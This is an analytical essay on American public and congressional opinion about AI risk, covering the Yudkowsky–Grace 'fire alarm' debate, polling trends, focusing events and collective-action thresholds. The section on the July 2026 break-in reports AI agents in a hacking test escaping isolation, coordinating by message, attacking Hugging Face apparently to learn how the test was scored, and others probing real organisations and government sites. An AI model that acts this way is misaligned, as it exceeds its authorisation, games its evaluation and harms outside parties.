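Enthusiastic posts about AI can come from real people. In the Associated Press poll of September 2026, 8 per cent of American adults, or about 20 million people, thought AI was developing too slowly. If a small fraction of them post every day, they could easily dominate a discussion. A reader who assumed that every such post was fake would misjudge public opinion in a different way.

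### What do members of Congress say about advanced AI?

Lawmakers' beliefs are harder to measure than the public's because lawmakers rarely answer surveys and have reasons to be careful about what they say. A blogger instead had the AI model Claude search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, and had a second model score them. *What Washington Says About AGI* reports that about 20 members took artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) seriously. About a third of those were mainly concerned about losing a race against China. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

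The scores are rough, as the blogger admits. A member with no quotes might be uninterested, know too little to comment, or be privately worried but unwilling to sound strange. One reader who works in policy warned that politicians' public statements can differ from their beliefs, and suggested comparing those statements with their votes. But votes are ambiguous too, since a member who is worried about AI may still vote against a particular bill because of a flaw in it.

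On 16 April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. Representative Dave Min's office posted an account, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on constituents. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards. Others raised narrower problems, such as fake pornography and federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots.

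None of these three is on the blogger's list of about 20. The list seems to be older than the roundtable, so they may have become more worried since then, perhaps because of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities several lawmakers brought up. Or they may have been worried all along and found it easier to say so once colleagues from both parties did. The roundtable can't show which explanation is right. It also isn't evidence of private views, since the lawmakers' names and words are on a public website.

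A survey of people who work on national security gives a better idea of what officials think when they aren't speaking to voters. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 practitioners, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people who have worked in Congress. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable. Most expected something like artificial general intelligence within a few years.

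The practitioners expressed much more alarm than the blogger found in Congress, but the two groups are not the same, and 93 per cent of the practitioners had worked on AI policy. They could also mean very different things by "acceptable". A general who would tolerate a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and one who would tolerate only 0.01 per cent could give the same answer even if they disagreed greatly about the danger.

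Seventy per cent of the practitioners said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people who build AI models for biology. If specialists in neighbouring fields don't know how much they agree, lawmakers probably know even less about what their colleagues think in private.

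### What should a widely reported majority do?

If people underestimate how many others are uneasy about AI, the polls of autumn 2026 should have helped to correct that impression. Local television audiences heard that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, through reports such as *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). Roser compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them.

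Suppose people had guessed before the poll that only 40 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Anyone who sees the report and trusts it should raise her guess almost to 64. But people tend to move only part of the way. In the experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, messages about the consensus among climate scientists closed only about 42 per cent of the gap between participants' average estimate and the true figure. If a quarter of the public see the AI report and respond like that, the average guess rises by

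0.25 × 0.42 × 24 ≈ 2.5 points,

to 42.5 per cent. One headline would therefore barely change the public's impression of itself, and campaigners would have to repeat the figure many times to get it near the truth.

Legislators and their staff are a much smaller audience and follow polls more closely, so the same report could correct more of their mistakes about public opinion. It could also mislead them. A senator who reads that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is moving too fast may conclude that they want a halt, but far fewer choose a halt when pollsters also offer a slowdown or safety standards.

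Publishing a poll about concern over AI doesn't make its results common knowledge, because a senator who sees them can't tell whether her colleagues have seen them too or would support her if she mentioned them. If a witness reads the results aloud at a committee hearing, the members present know that their colleagues heard them, so a member who is worried about AI has less reason to fear being the only one to say so.

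## Will any event make it plain to everyone that AI is dangerous?

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning no event that makes it socially acceptable for everyone at once to treat advanced AI as an urgent danger. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the group AI Impacts, replied that hardly any dangers come with such an alarm, and that people respond to many dangers without one. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's computers, an event that partly tests both views.

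### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students were less likely to report smoke when they were with others than when they were alone. He thinks they held back mainly because they were afraid of looking foolish, and that people mistake this fear for doubt about the danger. As evidence, he points out that people leave a building when an alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke coming under a door is a better sign of fire. If people cared only about the probability of a fire, they would respond more readily to the smoke.

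He offers a way to check whether the same thing is happening with AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within 15 years and feels this is too uncertain to act on. She should imagine that everyone else also puts the chance at 50 per cent and agrees about what to do. If acting then seems easy, her hesitation was about other people, because the probability hasn't changed.

According to this argument, an alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone in the building hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

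Yudkowsky then argues that no development short of AGI itself will make the danger plain to everyone. Even inventors can be badly wrong about how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. People outside the leading project know even less. AI researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. But work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy.

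People can also explain away any milestone. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky expected people to argue after every later success that the task took less general intelligence than they had thought.

He doubted that confident forecasts rested on much thought. At a conference where several famous researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured an answer. He also cited a survey, led by Grace, of 352 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about every occupation instead,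 the figure was 121 years, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

The stories about flight and uranium are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived sooner than expected. Practical fusion power, by contrast, has been late for decades. This delay supports his claim that confident forecasts deserve little trust, but it gives no reason to think AGI will come early.

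Yudkowsky concludes that people who plan to act when the alarm rings will act too late or never. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in 30 years, nobody would wait 25 years before thinking about it. Yudkowsky also expects institutions that ignore good reasons today to respond badly to the next sign. When his institute was raising money, people who planned to donate the next year often put it off again when that year came.

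### Do real fire alarms work like that?

Grace tentatively accepts that embarrassment holds people back, but she doubts that alarms overcome it. People often ignore alarms, as the research on evacuations also found. She describes filmed experiments in which people grew nervous when they heard an alarm but waited to be told what to do. They moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to leave. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace is unsure how far social awkwardness explains those deaths, and the alarm may have come too late.

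If fire alarms sometimes fail to make people leave, it is hard to see how they could create common knowledge. Someone who knows that people often ignore alarms can't conclude from hearing one that her colleagues will think it sensible to leave. It is also unclear what people would commonly know. They can't know that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one, and few people could say how likely a fire is when an alarm sounds.

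Grace suggests several other ways in which an alarm might get people out of a building:

- It wakes them, or tells them about a fire they can't see.
- It gives them evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement, so they can defend their caution if someone laughs.
- It carries authority, and staying would mean a quarrel with the university police or the fire brigade.
- It is unbearably loud, so even someone who isn't afraid has a reason to go.

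She thinks waking and alerting people is a large part of it. Several of these effects can occur in small amounts, without one decisive event. Someone who is worried about AI can already cite the median researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and doesn't have to rely on their own anxiety.

Much of Grace's evidence comes from films, tweets and her own reactions, so it can't show how often each explanation applies. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on alarms getting a group to act more reliably than smoke does, even if they don't work every time. Researchers could test this by putting groups of real participants in a smoky room with and without an alarm, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

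### Can concern grow without an alarm?

Grace looked for alarms in the history of other dangers and mostly found none. The table gives the nearest thing to an alarm in each of her examples.

| Danger | Nearest thing to an alarm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences | Several countries banned some uses of the chemicals responsible |
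| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | None; a few scientists worried about certain experiments | Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions, with some opposed to the end |
| Climate change | Many candidates, such as wildfires in California | Worry became normal on the political left but not everywhere |
| COVID-19 | None that everyone accepted | Concern rose and fell in waves and varied greatly from person to person |
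| Nuclear weapons | The bombing of Hiroshima | Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki |

The ozone example is less clear than the table suggests. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty. So the treaty followed a dramatic discovery as well as years of growing concern. Asilomar is a good example of a profession restraining itself without a disaster, but it involved a fairly small group of scientists, most of whom had no product to sell.

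In Grace's account, people usually test each other's reactions. One person asks casually whether anyone can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Once, she and her colleagues heard a very loud bang in a city square. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and secretly looked for news on her phone. She thinks the jokes were a cautious way to find out whether anyone was seriously alarmed. If someone had answered seriously, the group might have become more concerned.

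When one person does leave, she makes it less embarrassing for the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how fragile such a sequence can be. Suppose 100 people are in a smoky hall. One will leave whatever the others do, one will leave after seeing 1 person go, one after seeing 2, and so on up to 99. Each departure prompts the next until the hall is empty. Now suppose the person who needed to see 1 departure needs to see 2. The first person leaves and nobody follows, although the two crowds are almost identical. Concern can therefore spread gradually, as Grace says, but it can also stop spreading almost at once.

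One reader of Grace's reply made a similar objection. Alarms may well be rare, the reader wrote, but that is bad news, because there is little evidence that people coordinate effectively before a disaster without an alarm. The reader's main example was the international response to COVID-19, which Grace had cited as a case of people being cautious without one.

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that an official warning may not prompt action quickly enough. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments in Europe and America waited until the middle of March to close schools and ban gatherings. Six weeks is quick for such drastic measures, but an epidemic can grow greatly in that time. If infections double every three days, a one-week delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five.

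The pandemic also gives reason to doubt that an official alarm would lead governments to agree on what to do about AI. Every health ministry heard the alarm declared on 30 January, but governments still didn't share a view of how to respond. They may have doubted the danger, feared the economic damage or waited to see what their neighbours did.

Grace admits that the gradual process looks unhealthy and may not be good enough for AI. She disagrees with Yudkowsky partly about what to do in the meantime. She thinks people should allow for a bias against looking frightened and keep judging the evidence as it arrives. The lack of an alarm is not by itself a reason to act, since imaginary dangers don't have alarms either.

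### The break-in of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

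More disclosures followed. On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

These incidents seem closer to a fire alarm than a computer winning a board game does, because AI systems did something their makers had not authorised and harmed outsiders. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the danger was no longer only theoretical. But a sceptic can say that OpenAI told its agents to hack, failed to contain them and should have expected the result, so the lesson is about computer security. Someone who fears losing control of AI will answer that future developers will also make mistakes, with more capable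 systems. Yudkowsky predicted that the signs would be open to this kind of argument.

Other parts of his forecast have been less accurate. He expected prestigious heads of AI laboratories to keep dismissing talk of extinction until the end. But several signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in 2026. He allowed that respected people might speak out and make the subject more acceptable, but he couldn't see how this would change the overall picture. Grace thought such statements worked more like alarms than technical achievements do. Someone who repeats a famous scientist's warning has less reason to fear ridicule, because the scientist has taken responsibility for the judgement.

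### Did opinion change afterwards?

To measure the effect of the July attack, researchers would need answers to the same question from shortly before and after it. Most of the September polls can't provide these. CBS News, for example, compared its results with its previous polls only on worry about jobs, which it described as long-standing.

The next table lists questions that pollsters have asked more than once. Pew's question is about AI in daily life. The earlier Quinnipiac results come from the trend figures in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The other new figures come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The last column shows whether OpenAI traced the attack to its agents between the two polls.

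| Answer | Earlier | Later | Attack traced in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | No |
| The same question (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Yes |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | Unclear |
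| Opposed to new data centres in my area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | No |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 | Probably |
| Conservatives concerned about the same (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 | Probably |

The September Quinnipiac University Poll is the closest thing to a direct test, and it shows no increase in the share of people expecting more harm. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is roughly 4 points. The true change was probably between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2, so a large increase is very unlikely.

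This doesn't show that people ignored the news. The question is about their daily lives, and someone could be horrified by an attack on a software company without expecting it to affect theirs. Concern about human survival would be a better test, but there is no spring figure to compare with September's 73 per cent.

Opinion had moved much more in the year before the attack. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4, so much of the rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, and the share who said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 per cent. More people also started using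 AI for research.

This looks more like Grace's gradual process than a single alarm, though two polls can't show whether opinion changed slowly or all at once. Concern can also fall. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, then fell before returning to 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026. Gallup's article gives no interview dates, so it's unclear whether the 2026 survey took place before or after the attack.

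Pew's surveys show the clearest sudden change. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the pause letter and the extinction statement followed in spring 2023. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings.

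Annenberg's summer survey closed on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack, so it serves only as a baseline, though a good one because the researchers could interview the same people again. Between the winter and the summer, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, with increases from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. The share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. People can evidently come to oppose local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

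A fire alarm is supposed to reach everyone, but in YouGov's polling, concern that AI will end humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. CBS News, polling in the same week, reported that views on AI did not closely follow party, perhaps because it was summarising a wider range of questions.

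Grace noticed that a fear can become a mark of belonging to one political side. People then care mainly about what their own side thinks, and little about ridicule from the other. A liberal who fears AI may get approval from her friends, while a conservative with the same fear risks looking like a liberal. An event that frightens both equally could still lead only the liberal to speak.

Worry also seems to have grown outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links the rise in Britain to a week of public warnings rather than to one incident.

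None of these questions measures embarrassment, which is what a fire alarm is supposed to remove. People could become much more willing to talk about AI risk without becoming more worried, and no figure in the table would change. A pollster could ask people whether they would feel foolish telling a colleague that AI might cause human extinction, and repeat the question after the next incident.

### What have other disasters done to opinion and policy?

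Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

Nuclear accidents are a useful comparison because nuclear power, like AI, is a dreaded technology that experts disagree about. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In polls for CBS and the New York Times, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in July 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979. Some of that 23-point fall may have happened before the accident, but it is far larger than any change in the AI polls after July 2026. Support partly recovered in the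 following months, although opponents outnumbered supporters for most of the 1980s.

The accident's effect on policy is harder to judge. American orders for new reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident probably helped to end a failing expansion, and American companies ordered no new reactors for decades afterwards.

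The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 shows that even a very large event may do little to change public opinion in another country. A few days before the disaster, Gallup found that 57 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy. A year later the figure was the same. American regulators approved new reactors in February 2012, for the first time in more than 30 years.

Germany did the opposite. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, but within days of the Fukushima disaster it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. Germans had seen the same pictures as Americans. The difference was that Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, an established Green party and an earlier plan for closing the reactors, and one of its richest states was about to hold an election.

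Birkland's comparison of several kinds of disaster also suggests that an event changes policy mainly when an organised group is ready to use it. Earthquakes gave American scientists and engineers opportunities to argue for stronger buildings. No comparable group pushed for change after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law, ending a dispute over liability that had lasted about 14 years. Much of the work on that law had been done before the ship ran aground.

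The Hugging Face attack meets only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it revealed the possibility of greater harm. But the public learned about it in stages. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI then connected it to its own agents, and the details came out six weeks after the attack. It killed nobody, and most people had probably never heard of the victim. Based on research on nuclear accidents, one would expect the attack to have a small effect on opinion.

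An event can change policy without convincing everyone. Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima, though most Americans continued to support nuclear power. Campaigners for an AI pause may therefore gain more from having a detailed proposal and allies in government ready than from waiting for an incident that nobody can dispute. Their opponents can also prepare, and would probably use the same incident to argue for better security instead of a pause.

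### Could people build an alarm?

Grace points out that people designed fire alarms to detect a small amount of smoke, taught each other what the noise meant, and gave someone the authority to clear the building. She thinks people could do something similar for AI, and that there may be no AI alarm only because nobody has built one.

She suggests making decisions early and from a distance. An official who writes a fire policy in a quiet office doesn't look frightened, and the people who later follow it are only obeying the rules. For example, a government might decide that if an AI system breaks into an outside organisation's computers, its developer must stop testing it until an independent inspector allows the work to continue. After an incident, the developer would need a good reason to carry on, and the inspector wouldn't have to persuade anybody that concern was reasonable.

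Companies could also make such an agreement among themselves, but Kommersant notes that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, it might look like collusion and break American antitrust law. A government rule would avoid much of that problem.

Yudkowsky's argument about institutions suggests this is too hopeful, because a society sensible enough to build the alarm would already be taking the danger seriously. Taiwan is one counterexample. It handled parts of the 2003 SARS epidemic badly, then set up a command centre for epidemics, which it activated on 20 January 2020, ten days before the World Health Organization declared an emergency. But Taiwan had lived through SARS, and nobody has yet had a comparable experience with advanced AI.

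People would also have to agree in advance on what should trigger the alarm, and those who now disagree about the danger would probably disagree about the trigger too. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, and a high one might be reached too late. Grace admits that an official alarm would not necessarily be more accurate than an ordinary person's judgment, just as a smoke detector in a university dormitory goes off for burnt toast as well as for fires. She thinks it might still be an improvement, because stopping at somewhat arbitrary times could be safer than being consistently too relaxed.

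## When does concern about AI become action?

Most Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026 that AI was developing too fast, but hardly any said it decided their vote in November. A worried person may do nothing because other issues matter more to her, because she can't see anything useful to do, or because she is waiting for others to act first.

### How much did AI matter in the 2026 elections?

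Issue salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues, whatever her opinion on it. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it 11th of 16 issues, behind the economy at 84 per cent.

Even the 44 per cent figure overstates how decisive AI was, because voters could call any number of issues very important. The figures for the 16 issues add up to 823 per cent, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. If each voter had picked one of those issues at random, roughly 5 per cent (44 ÷ 823) would have picked AI.

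Other polls also put AI well below the cost of living. In October, 35 per cent of adults told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, while 60 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. The figure for AI had risen from 7 per cent the previous December.

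Voters can want a policy without choosing a candidate because of it. After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave the lowest figure for AI's influence, saying it was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

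One per cent of voters can still decide a close race. If all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two points. But Buchanan's figure doesn't show which way they voted or whether they would have voted differently without AI.

CBS News seems to contradict him, reporting in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that over half of voters in an exit poll called AI data centres a major factor. However, roughly nine in ten voters in the same poll called government corruption one, so "major factor" is a low bar. When voters had to pick one issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

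How important voters consider an issue matters to legislators because it affects what they think voters will reward. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 per cent expected inflation to be. A legislator whose staff don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters has little electoral reason to spend her limited time on an AI bill.

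Voters who do care about AI may also not know whom to support. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### Why did people act on data centres?

In November, Americans voted directly on one part of the AI industry, data centres. The side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills explains that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

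Boudreau found that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their own community rose from 32 per cent to 58 per cent in the nine months to September. Some candidates had already campaigned on this opposition. In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after running advertisements that promised to "stop data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

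Most opponents of data centers don't seem to have been acting on warnings about losing control of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports a survey that asked 1,000 adults for their reasons in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

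Those answers may understate the role of AI, because people who fear it may find it easier to talk about their electricity bills. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". When he explained that data centres support services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough.

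A ballot measure on a data center also makes acting unusually easy. Voters are already at the polling station, the measure concerns a specific building, and they can see the result if their side wins. They have no comparable way to vote on how fast a laboratory improves its models. Local bans might slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but developers can often build somewhere else.

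It is less clear that data centres changed who won office. In the survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 48 per cent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting intention after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but opponents may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre nearby, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

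### Does fear work if people have nothing to do?

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behavior by frightening them about a danger. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of when such messages work. In this model, a person first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the danger seems minor, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she can take it (self-efficacy).

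A person frightened by a warning tries to reduce the danger if she thinks the recommended action would work and that she can manage it. Otherwise she tries to reduce her fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* calls these responses danger control and fear control.

Someone who reads that AI could end humanity can easily email her representative, so her self-efficacy is high. But she may doubt that an email will affect what AI companies do. If she does, Witte's model implies that a more frightening warning would make her more likely to stop listening.

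Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues combined experiments from 1962 to 2014, with 248 samples and over 27,000 people. They found that fear appeals usually work and identified no circumstances in which they backfire, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that if half of the people who saw a mild message responded, about 61 per cent of those who saw a frightening one would. Messages worked better if they explained how to avoid the harm, but they had some effect even if they didn't.

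Albarracín still advised against using fear alone. She thought teaching people the skills they need would usually work better, and noted that the experiments mostly compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, rather than frightened people with calm ones (Medical Xpress, *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all*, 2015).

Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2013. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied the threat and the efficacy of the response separately. In these experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Few experiments met these conditions, so the result is less certain than Albarracín's, but it bears more directly on whether frightened people act. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes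 the wider dispute, in which critics argue that fear makes people defensive and defenders point to its average effects.

Researchers who study vaccination messages rarely measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. It reported an experiment by Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki in rural Nigeria, where women who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than women who saw a plain one. Paying women to come to the clinic did increase the number who came.

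Nearly all of this research is about health, where a person can protect herself whatever her neighbours do. Slowing down AI would take many people, so how useful an action seems depends partly on whether people expect others to join in.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she does. At that point, she expects to gain more than she loses by acting. In the example of the smoky hall, 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 all left. When the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person left.

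For everyone to act, the number of people whose thresholds have been met must exceed the number already acting until everyone has joined. In the group that stalls, one person is acting and only one threshold has been met. An observer might conclude that the group contains one radical and 99 people who don't care. In a more extreme case, nobody acts because each of the 100 people would act only after seeing one other person do so.

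Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, argue that real groups are less fragile, because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In their model, the chance that someone acts is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is her threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. Suppose m is 0.2 and one person in the stalled group has acted. Each of the two people with a threshold of 2 now has a 45 per cent chance of acting. Adding up the chances for all 100 people gives an average of about four people acting in the next round, instead of one. In their simulations, a little randomness of this kind made the outcome depend much less on exactly who was in the group. It could also start a movement in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

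In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After a group settled on a name, the researchers added actors who always used a different one.

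When actors made up less than 25 per cent of a group, only about 6 per cent of the other members adopted the new name, on average. Between 72 and 100 per cent did once the actors' share was 25 per cent or more, and one extra actor could be enough to reach that threshold.

Campaigners can't simply apply the 25 per cent figure to AI. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and the threshold in the researchers' model rises if people remember more past rounds. The actors also never switched to the majority's name. By contrast, 30 per cent of Americans chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, but giving a pollster that answer once is very different from acting on it every day. Nobody in the experiment gained by being the only person to use a name, whereas an AI company might gain a great deal by continuing while its rivals paused.

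### How joint letters and conditional promises help

An employee might be willing to criticise her industry if 49 colleagues did the same, but she can't easily find them without speaking up first. A joint letter can solve this problem. Suppose organisers approach the stalled group of 100 and promise to publish a letter only if at least 50 people sign. The 50 people with thresholds of 49 or less can sign safely, because each will appear beside at least 49 others. After publication, the person with a threshold of 50 joins, then the one with 51, and so on until all 100 have signed without anyone changing their mind about AI.

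The employees' letter of July 2026 offered some of this protection, because readers saw more than a thousand signers on the first day. Signers could also withhold their names, which made signing safer but gave hesitant colleagues fewer people to follow. Their request was also cautious, because they asked for the means to slow down the whole industry, not for their own employers to stop while others carried on.

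More senior people spoke up after the letter. By December, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly backed "pacing the frontier", as 80,000 Hours notes, and Alexandr Wang of Meta had given his own warning. This timing is consistent with the letter having made it easier to speak, but there are other explanations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the letter himself and might have written his September essay anyway. Common Dreams reports that Wang was implicitly reacting to a mathematician's unverified claim that Anthropic's Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem.

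An executive can also make speaking first less risky by making a conditional promise, such as to slow down if rivals do. Suppose five companies would each slow down if the other four did. All five can honestly say so and still continue at full speed, because none of them can be sure that the rest will keep their word. To slow down together, they would need an agreement that starts for everyone at once and that outsiders can check. An executive can also choose a condition that she expects nobody to meet, which lets her make the promise without expecting to slow down.

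### What followed the calls for a pause?

The table shows what happened within a year of the main calls, or within about five months for the employees' letter.

| Call | Signatures | What companies did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 | No leading laboratory announced the six-month pause; Google and Anthropic released models that rivalled GPT-4 | The US Senate held hearings, the president ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act |
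| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 at first | Seven American companies, and later 16 from around the world, made voluntary safety commitments | Britain hosted a summit where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks |
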